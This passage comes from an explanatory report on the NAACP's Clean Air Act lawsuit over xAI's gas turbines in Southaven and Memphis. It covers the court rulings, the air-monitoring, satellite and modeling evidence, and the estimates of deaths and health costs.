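A case like this can take years, so on May 6 the NAACP requested a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. By then xAI had 33 turbines, which could emit 2,508 tons of NOx a year according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57 turbines in June, and Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request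 to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported 69 in October. The plaintiffs' lawyers now estimate that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

Lin also reported that Mississippi had let xAI run some of the turbines for five months beyond the original one-year limit because the permitted ones were late. The extension is awkward for the state's position because the limit was a condition of the exemption. The agency maintains that the turbines comply with its regulations.

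### What xAI and the Justice Department argued

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on June 15. Its main defense was that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt. This differs from the nonroad-engine theory in Memphis because it relies on Mississippi's own air plan. The plan lists 15 kinds of exemption from its permit rules, and one covers "mobile sources". None covers temporary sources. The NAACP answered that the term refers to vehicles and machines that pollute while moving, such as trucks, trains and construction equipment. It also argued that a state agency could not use a letter to waive a plan that EPA had approved.

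The company also challenged the NAACP's right to sue. In a July brief quoted in MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), it objected that the plaintiffs wanted to sue "on behalf of others", either their members or the government. It argued that neither the Clean Air Act nor Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, allowed this.

On the same day as xAI's motion, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. It argued that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, so a private suit cannot continue over the government's objection. It also called the data center a matter of national security. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, supported dismissal.

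The department seems to have made a basic mistake. The Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to the head of EPA, and the motion did not include him. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the department fixed this in July by adding EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin.

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled by September. The department treated her silence as a refusal and appealed on September 18 to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. It asked that court to pause the case, and xAI filed a brief in support. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quoted xAI's claim that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict that the brief did not name. Lin reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran.

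If this is true, suddenly shutting down Colossus 2 could do real harm, and a judge would have to weigh that before granting an injunction. That harm is a much weaker reason to dismiss the case, because a court could find that xAI broke the law and still give it time to install controls or find other power.

The dispute matters beyond Memphis because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out, nearly every major federal environmental statute has a citizen-suit provision. If the government could end any such suit, citizens could enforce these laws only when the administration had no objection. They would lose that power when regulators have sided with the company, which is when they most need it.

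### Judge Brown's October rulings

The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case because Brown had not yet ruled. On October 19, she let the government join the suit but held that it could not end the suit alone. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow the government to do so. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act.

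The text of the law supports her. The Clean Air Act blocks a citizen suit when the government is diligently pursuing its own case, and it lets EPA intervene in a citizen suit, but it does not give the government power to dismiss one. Congress explicitly granted that power in the False Claims Act, under which private parties sue over fraud against the government and the government can dismiss a case over the objection of the person who brought it.

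Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reproduced her main conclusions from news reports. She held that the NAACP had standing under the Act and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. She also held that citizen suits violate neither Article II nor the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much government power Congress can give private parties. She reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power."

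Neither order finds that xAI broke the law. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The NAACP still has to prove its factual claims, including the number of turbines and their potential to emit.

However, the "mobile sources" ruling is central to the case. xAI has never claimed to have a permit for the temporary turbines. Its defense on the merits is that it didn't need one, and Brown has rejected its main argument for that. Unless the facts about the turbines turn out quite different from those in the complaint, or a higher court disagrees with her, xAI will probably have trouble avoiding liability. The state's letter may then be more useful for reducing the penalty than for avoiding an adverse verdict.

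### The claims still open

The Justice Department had to file a formal pleading by October 23 to stay in the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). It met the deadline with a claim against the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported that the department asked Brown to declare that its right to intervene includes a right to dismiss the suit. She had rejected that argument four days earlier, so the department was most likely preparing for an appeal. Her October 30 ruling on Article II makes the claim less likely to succeed in her court, but as of early November there was no report that she had decided it.

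Brown considered the department's September appeal premature. Now that she has ruled, the Fifth Circuit's reason for refusing a pause no longer applies, and the department could ask for one again. A party usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal a refusal to dismiss, but the government may argue that its constitutional claim qualifies for one of the exceptions.

Brown also appears not to have ruled on the preliminary injunction, almost six months after the NAACP requested it as an emergency measure. The delay favors xAI. The five-month extension for the earliest turbines runs out around the end of 2026. If the permitted turbines arrive and the company removes the temporary ones, the request could become moot, as the appeal in Memphis reportedly did. The claim for penalties would probably survive, because it covers days on which the turbines have already run.

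## What measurements and models show about the air

The lawsuits depend on what xAI's turbines could emit, so the NAACP can win without showing what anyone in Memphis breathed. There is little evidence of what people breathed, mainly because the government had no air monitor in South Memphis when the turbines arrived.

### Government monitors

The Shelby County Health Department's five established monitoring stations are all north or east of the neighborhoods closest to xAI. Its *2026 Ambient Air Monitoring Network Plan* (2026) lists the Memphis area's highest values for 2023 to 2025, which EPA compares with its standards. The annual PM2.5 value was 8.6 micrograms per cubic meter, just under the standard of 9. The ozone value was 73 parts per billion (ppb), above the standard of 70. In June 2025, SELC asked EPA to declare the county in violation of the ozone standard, which would bring stricter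 rules.

In early 2024, before xAI announced its data center, residents complained that the south of the county had no station, and County Mayor Lee Harris asked the department to build one. The department won a federal grant and chose a lot beside a school in Riverview, a neighborhood northeast of Colossus 1. By May 2026 the shelter was in place, and the department aimed to start collecting data on July 1, pending EPA's approval.

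The new station will be of limited use in the dispute over the turbines, because it will measure only carbon monoxide and ozone, not nitrogen dioxide or PM2.5. The ozone readings will also be hard to interpret. Fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone before slower reactions in sunlight create more of it, so a station close to a large source of NOx can record low ozone. The department had worried about this effect at Riverview but went ahead because no other station covered the area when the wind blew from the north or east.

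Nitrogen dioxide measurements would be the most useful for assessing the turbines, but official data are scarce. One of the department's instruments, at Shelby Farms in the east of the city, malfunctioned in the summers of 2024 and 2025 and failed to capture data. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that the nearest recently active nitrogen dioxide monitor was 25 kilometers from the Southaven plant. As of May, EPA's records had no 2026 data from that monitor.

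### The city's two-day test

The city of Memphis does not regulate air quality, but after months of criticism it paid for a test. On June 13 and 16, 2025, the consulting firm EnSafe placed samplers at City Hall, at a site in Whitehaven and at Macedonia Missionary Baptist Church in Southwest Memphis. Each ran for 10 to 13 hours. Nearly every result was below the detection limit, the smallest amount the laboratory could measure. The exceptions were a trace of formaldehyde at City Hall and brief carbon monoxide peaks of 1 or 2 parts per million.

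The Memphis Flyer reported that the city called the results "definitive and reassuring", although the city's news release also described them as "only a snapshot in time". The test could not show whether particle levels were acceptable, because its detection limits were too high. For respirable particles, which include PM2.5, the limits ranged from 31 to 42 micrograms per cubic meter. Air with 27 micrograms of PM2.5, three times the annual standard, would have come back as "not detected". Three of the six samples had limits above the daily standard of 35 micrograms.

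The nitrogen dioxide results are more informative. Their limits were 19 to 25 ppb, well under the annual standard of 53 ppb, so average levels on those two days were low at all three sites. The tests could still have missed a short spike, because one hour at 100 ppb, the level of EPA's hourly standard, adds only about 8 ppb to a 12-hour average.

The wind was another problem. Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 (2025) that it would not have carried xAI's emissions to the church. "The design was just flawed," she said. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed. They seem to be mostly right, because Boxtown is east of Colossus 1 and the wind was generally from the south or south-southwest. But the testers noted a west wind when they collected that day's samples on the evening of June 13, so the church may have been downwind for part of the day. Its sampler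 was under a staircase, and Pollitt said good monitors need unobstructed air. The city declined to comment on the wind.

SELC mainly criticized the city for not measuring ozone. SELC lawyer Patrick Anderson called it irresponsible to tell Memphians they faced "no dangerous pollutant levels" when existing data showed a smog problem. His objection to the city's wording is fair, but measuring ozone at the church would have revealed little about the turbines, because ozone from their NOx mostly forms farther downwind.

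### Modeling and satellite data for Colossus 1

The research most favorable to xAI came from the University of Memphis. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* reported that Chunrong Jia modeled the turbines' emissions in spring 2025 and found no threat to local air quality, provided that xAI's claims were accurate. He acknowledged "huge uncertainty". Jia, Titu and Batbaatar later described the work in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They used the company's emission figures in an EPA-recommended computer model to calculate how the pollution would spread over Boxtown and Riverview. PM2.5 rose by about 1 percent, from a level they considered already above the national limit. Nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide stayed well below their standards.

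The model's results depend heavily on its emission figures. The company had reported 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year, exactly the limit in the permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls. If the NOx figure also came from the permit application, the modeled site emits less than a twentieth of the NOx that SELC thought the 35 unpermitted turbines could emit. The model may be a good forecast for the permitted turbines but show little about the preceding year.

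Jia and his co-authors checked the model in two ways. First, they found no significant change in satellite data on fine particles after September 1, 2024, when the data center began operating. However, some turbines had been on site since June, and particles are a poor marker for turbines whose main uncontrolled emission is NOx. Second, they compared their predictions for particles and nitrogen dioxide with the city's test results and said the two "aligned closely." But the laboratory had detected neither pollutant, so its results would have fit almost any prediction below the detection limits.

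Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, studied nitrogen dioxide at the request of TIME, which published *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* in August 2025. They used two satellite instruments, NASA's TEMPO, which scans North America every daylight hour, and the European TROPOMI, which passes over about once a day. Both measure how much sunlight nitrogen dioxide has absorbed to determine the amount of the gas in the column of air below. Fu and Sun removed cloudy scenes and outliers, adjusted for weather and compared the periods before and after June 2024.

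Average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 percent. Peak levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown. Sun reasonably argued that peaks matter more for health, but they are weak evidence of a trend. The 79 percent increase is the difference between the highest hourly values in each period, so a single unusual hour could produce it. TEMPO began observing only in August 2023, so the earlier period was also probably shorter, and there were fewer chances to record an extreme.

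Fu and Sun did not attribute the whole change to the turbines. They pointed to traffic and the nearby Allen gas plant, which was running more than before. Some of Allen's extra output may have been for xAI, since the Tennessee Valley Authority had allocated the company 150 megawatts. Their results are consistent with a modest effect from Colossus 1 but don't establish how large it was.

### MCAP's sensors

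On July 2, 2025, a week after the city announced its results, Justin J. Pearson said MCAP would spend $250,000 on its own monitoring. MCAP worked with the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health INpowering Communities (CEEJH), a research group founded by Sacoby Wilson. MCAP found residents to host sensors, and CEEJH analyzed the data. The Sierra Club, which had signed the August 2024 letter about the turbines, helped fund the monitoring.

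*Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) described the report the two groups released on May 21, 2026. The report covers PM2.5 from November 11 to March 11 at three sites: Boxtown, the Westwood/Whitehaven area and Southaven. In Westwood/Whitehaven, the average was above 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and about 75 percent of the hours were above 9. The Memphis Flyer reported that 62 percent of the hours were above 9 for all three sites together, while MLK50 gave the 75 percent figure for all three.

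The Health Department objected to both the equipment and the comparison. The groups used inexpensive PurpleAir sensors, which estimate particle levels from scattered laser light. The department said the sensors can read too high in cold, humid weather, and that the highest readings came on such days. Vivek Ravichandran, CEEJH's research director, answered that his team had run the sensors beside official monitors at Shelby Farms for a month and applied EPA's correction formula. The department wanted repeated checks and said it verified its own monitors monthly.

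Repeated checks would have been better, since one month cannot cover every kind of weather. But official equipment can also be inaccurate. After a software update in October 2023, the department's light-scattering monitor at Shelby Farms read so high that its PM2.5 data could not count toward the national standard for two years.

The department's other objection was that the standard of 9 applies to a full year, and officially to an average over three years. An hour above 9 is not a violation, and even a place that meets the standard will have many such hours. The four-month average is more useful than the count of hours. If Westwood/Whitehaven averaged 15 for four months, the average *x* for the other eight would have to satisfy:

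(4 × 15 + 8 × *x*) ÷ 12 = 9, so *x* = 6

An average of 6 would be low for a county whose three-year value is 8.6. Alternatively, the true winter average could have been 9, but only if the sensors read about two-thirds too high even after correction. Neither is impossible, but Westwood/Whitehaven probably had more particle pollution than the annual standard allows. The department's statement that no official monitor had exceeded EPA standards in 2026 doesn't contradict this, because none of those monitors was there.

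Ravichandran overstated the distance, however, when he said the closest county station was 15 to 20 miles from some South Memphis neighborhoods. The department's particle samplers on Alabama Avenue, near downtown, are about 12 miles from the Southaven plant, which is farther south than any part of Memphis.

Even if the readings are accurate, they cannot show that xAI caused the pollution. The unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 were gone months before the sensors started. The permitted ones remained, and turbines were running at Southaven, but the area's other industries were also operating. The highest readings came from a site near railroad tracks and industrial buildings. The researchers took the high overnight levels as a sign of industrial sources because traffic is lighter at night, but night air also mixes less, so pollution from any source near the ground tends to linger.

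The groups also measured ozone, using a different device. Ozone did not stay above the level of the federal standard, but it peaked above that level about every five days, in the season when ozone is usually lowest. These peaks are not necessarily violations, because the standard applies to an eight-hour average.

The most important gap in the May report was that it did not trace where the particles came from. CEEJH planned a follow-up that would use wind speed and direction to do this. MCAP released its next air quality report on September 30, 2026. At a press conference on October 6, the day of the postponed moratorium vote, Justin Pearson disputed the Health Department's claims about the company's pollution, according to The Daily Memphian's *Justin J. Pearson disputes Health Department claims surrounding SpaceXAI’s air pollution*.

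### The Southaven plant from space

The clearest evidence that xAI's turbines have changed the air comes from Mississippi. Qiang and his colleagues, geographers in Hong Kong, compared TEMPO's afternoon scans of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with scans from the same hours and dates in the previous two years. They subtracted the levels in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometers away to remove changes that affected the whole region. Within 5 kilometers of the turbines, the excess had grown by about 49 percent of the earlier average. It was more than twice as large in August and September.

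Several further results make it unlikely that anything other than the turbines caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without catalysts, and it extended downwind. TROPOMI also recorded it, and among 656 urban locations in the United States, none had a more unusual increase in any year since 2020. The two nearby Tennessee Valley Authority plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

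About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was largest. Roughly two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, and 93 percent of those Tennessee residents are Black. The satellites measure gas in the whole column of air, so the increase does not directly show what people breathed at ground level or whether concentrations there exceeded a federal standard.

The plant's NOx emissions are less certain. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated an average of 870 kilograms an hour, plus or minus 165, after February 2026. They rotated TEMPO's images so that the wind always pointed the same way, averaged them over two weeks and calculated the flow of gas across the plume. This gave 489 kilograms an hour, which they multiplied by 1.78 because the same method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power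 plants with monitors in their stacks.

Qiang and colleagues estimated emissions of 216 kilograms an hour for April to July, a quarter of the other figure. They based this on the list of turbines, each model's emission rate and how much each turbine ran. The two periods overlap, so the difference in timing cannot explain the gap.

The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Qiang and colleagues put the turbines without catalysts at about 0.46 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour. Gauld and colleagues calculated that such turbines had an average capacity of 933.5 megawatts over their period. Running all of them at full power without a break would give:

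933.5 × 0.46 ≈ 430 kilograms an hour

That is half of Gauld and colleagues' average. Over a year, 870 kilograms an hour would come to about 8,400 tons, while the NAACP's own lawyers estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000. Scheduled gas deliveries limit how much fuel the turbines can have burned, and for mid-July to September they imply emissions of 181 to 309 kilograms an hour. The higher estimate could be right only if the turbines were much dirtier in use than in tests, perhaps because the water injection was working badly.

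Even 216 kilograms of NOx an hour is more than four times the 47 that Gauld and colleagues calculated from the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. The difference shows how much NOx the delay in replacing the temporary turbines adds, though the higher rate does not violate that permit.

The Southaven results also help explain the weak signal at Colossus 1. If the 35 turbines there had emitted their potential 2,000 tons a year, they would have averaged about 207 kilograms an hour, nearly the lower estimate for Southaven. Emissions that large should have raised average nitrogen dioxide nearby by far more than 3 percent. The comparison is rough because Fu and Sun averaged over a different area and period, but it suggests that Colossus 1 emitted well below its potential for most of that time.

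### Estimates of deaths and health costs

Researchers estimate deaths from the turbines statistically because no individual death can be traced to them. They model how emissions change PM2.5 in each place, then multiply the number of people there by their normal death rate and by the extra risk that earlier studies found for such a change. They then assign a dollar value to each death. These values, rather than medical bills, make up most of the "damages" in the studies.

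For the temporary turbines at Southaven, Qiang and colleagues estimated 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at about $49 million. Using a more recent study of the risk raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Both estimates count only particles that form in the air from NOx, leaving out the turbines' direct particle emissions, ozone and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, so the true figure may be higher. Because particles from NOx take hours to form, only half the estimated deaths occur within about 150 kilometers of the turbines. Mississippi allowed the turbines, but more than 80 percent of the estimated deaths are in other states.

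Nearly all this harm comes from turbines without catalysts. The researchers estimate that a catalyst on a new turbine would prevent about $1.50 of damage for every dollar it costs over 30 years, but would prevent less damage than it costs over a single temporary stay. A regulator who considers each stay separately, as EPA does in its 2026 rule on temporary turbines, could therefore reject a catalyst that would be worthwhile over the turbine's life.

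SELC commissioned a separate estimate for the 41 permanent turbines and released it on February 16, 2026, the day before Mississippi's hearing on the permit. Michael Cork, a Harvard-trained environmental health scientist, led the work at Empower Analytics. According to Oil & Gas Watch, he projected two to three additional premature deaths a year and increases in PM2.5 as far away as Germantown and North Memphis. The NAACP (2026) gave the damages as $30 million to $44 million a year and called the study "independent", although SELC, its own law firm, had commissioned it.

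The estimate is plausible. At the roughly $11 million per death that Qiang and colleagues' figures imply, two to three deaths account for $22 million to $33 million, and Cork also counted asthma attacks, heart attacks and hospital admissions. But it is a forecast for turbines that were not yet running, so its accuracy depends on how much they run and how well their controls work. It also covers only PM2.5. The benefit of replacing the temporary turbines can't be calculated by subtracting Cork's estimate of deaths from the estimate for those turbines, because the two studies count different pollution.

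On April 9, SELC appealed Mississippi's permit for the 41 turbines on behalf of the NAACP, the Safe and Sound Coalition, and Young, Gifted & Green. SELC argued that the permit relied on faulty data that understated pollution from the plant and nearby sources.
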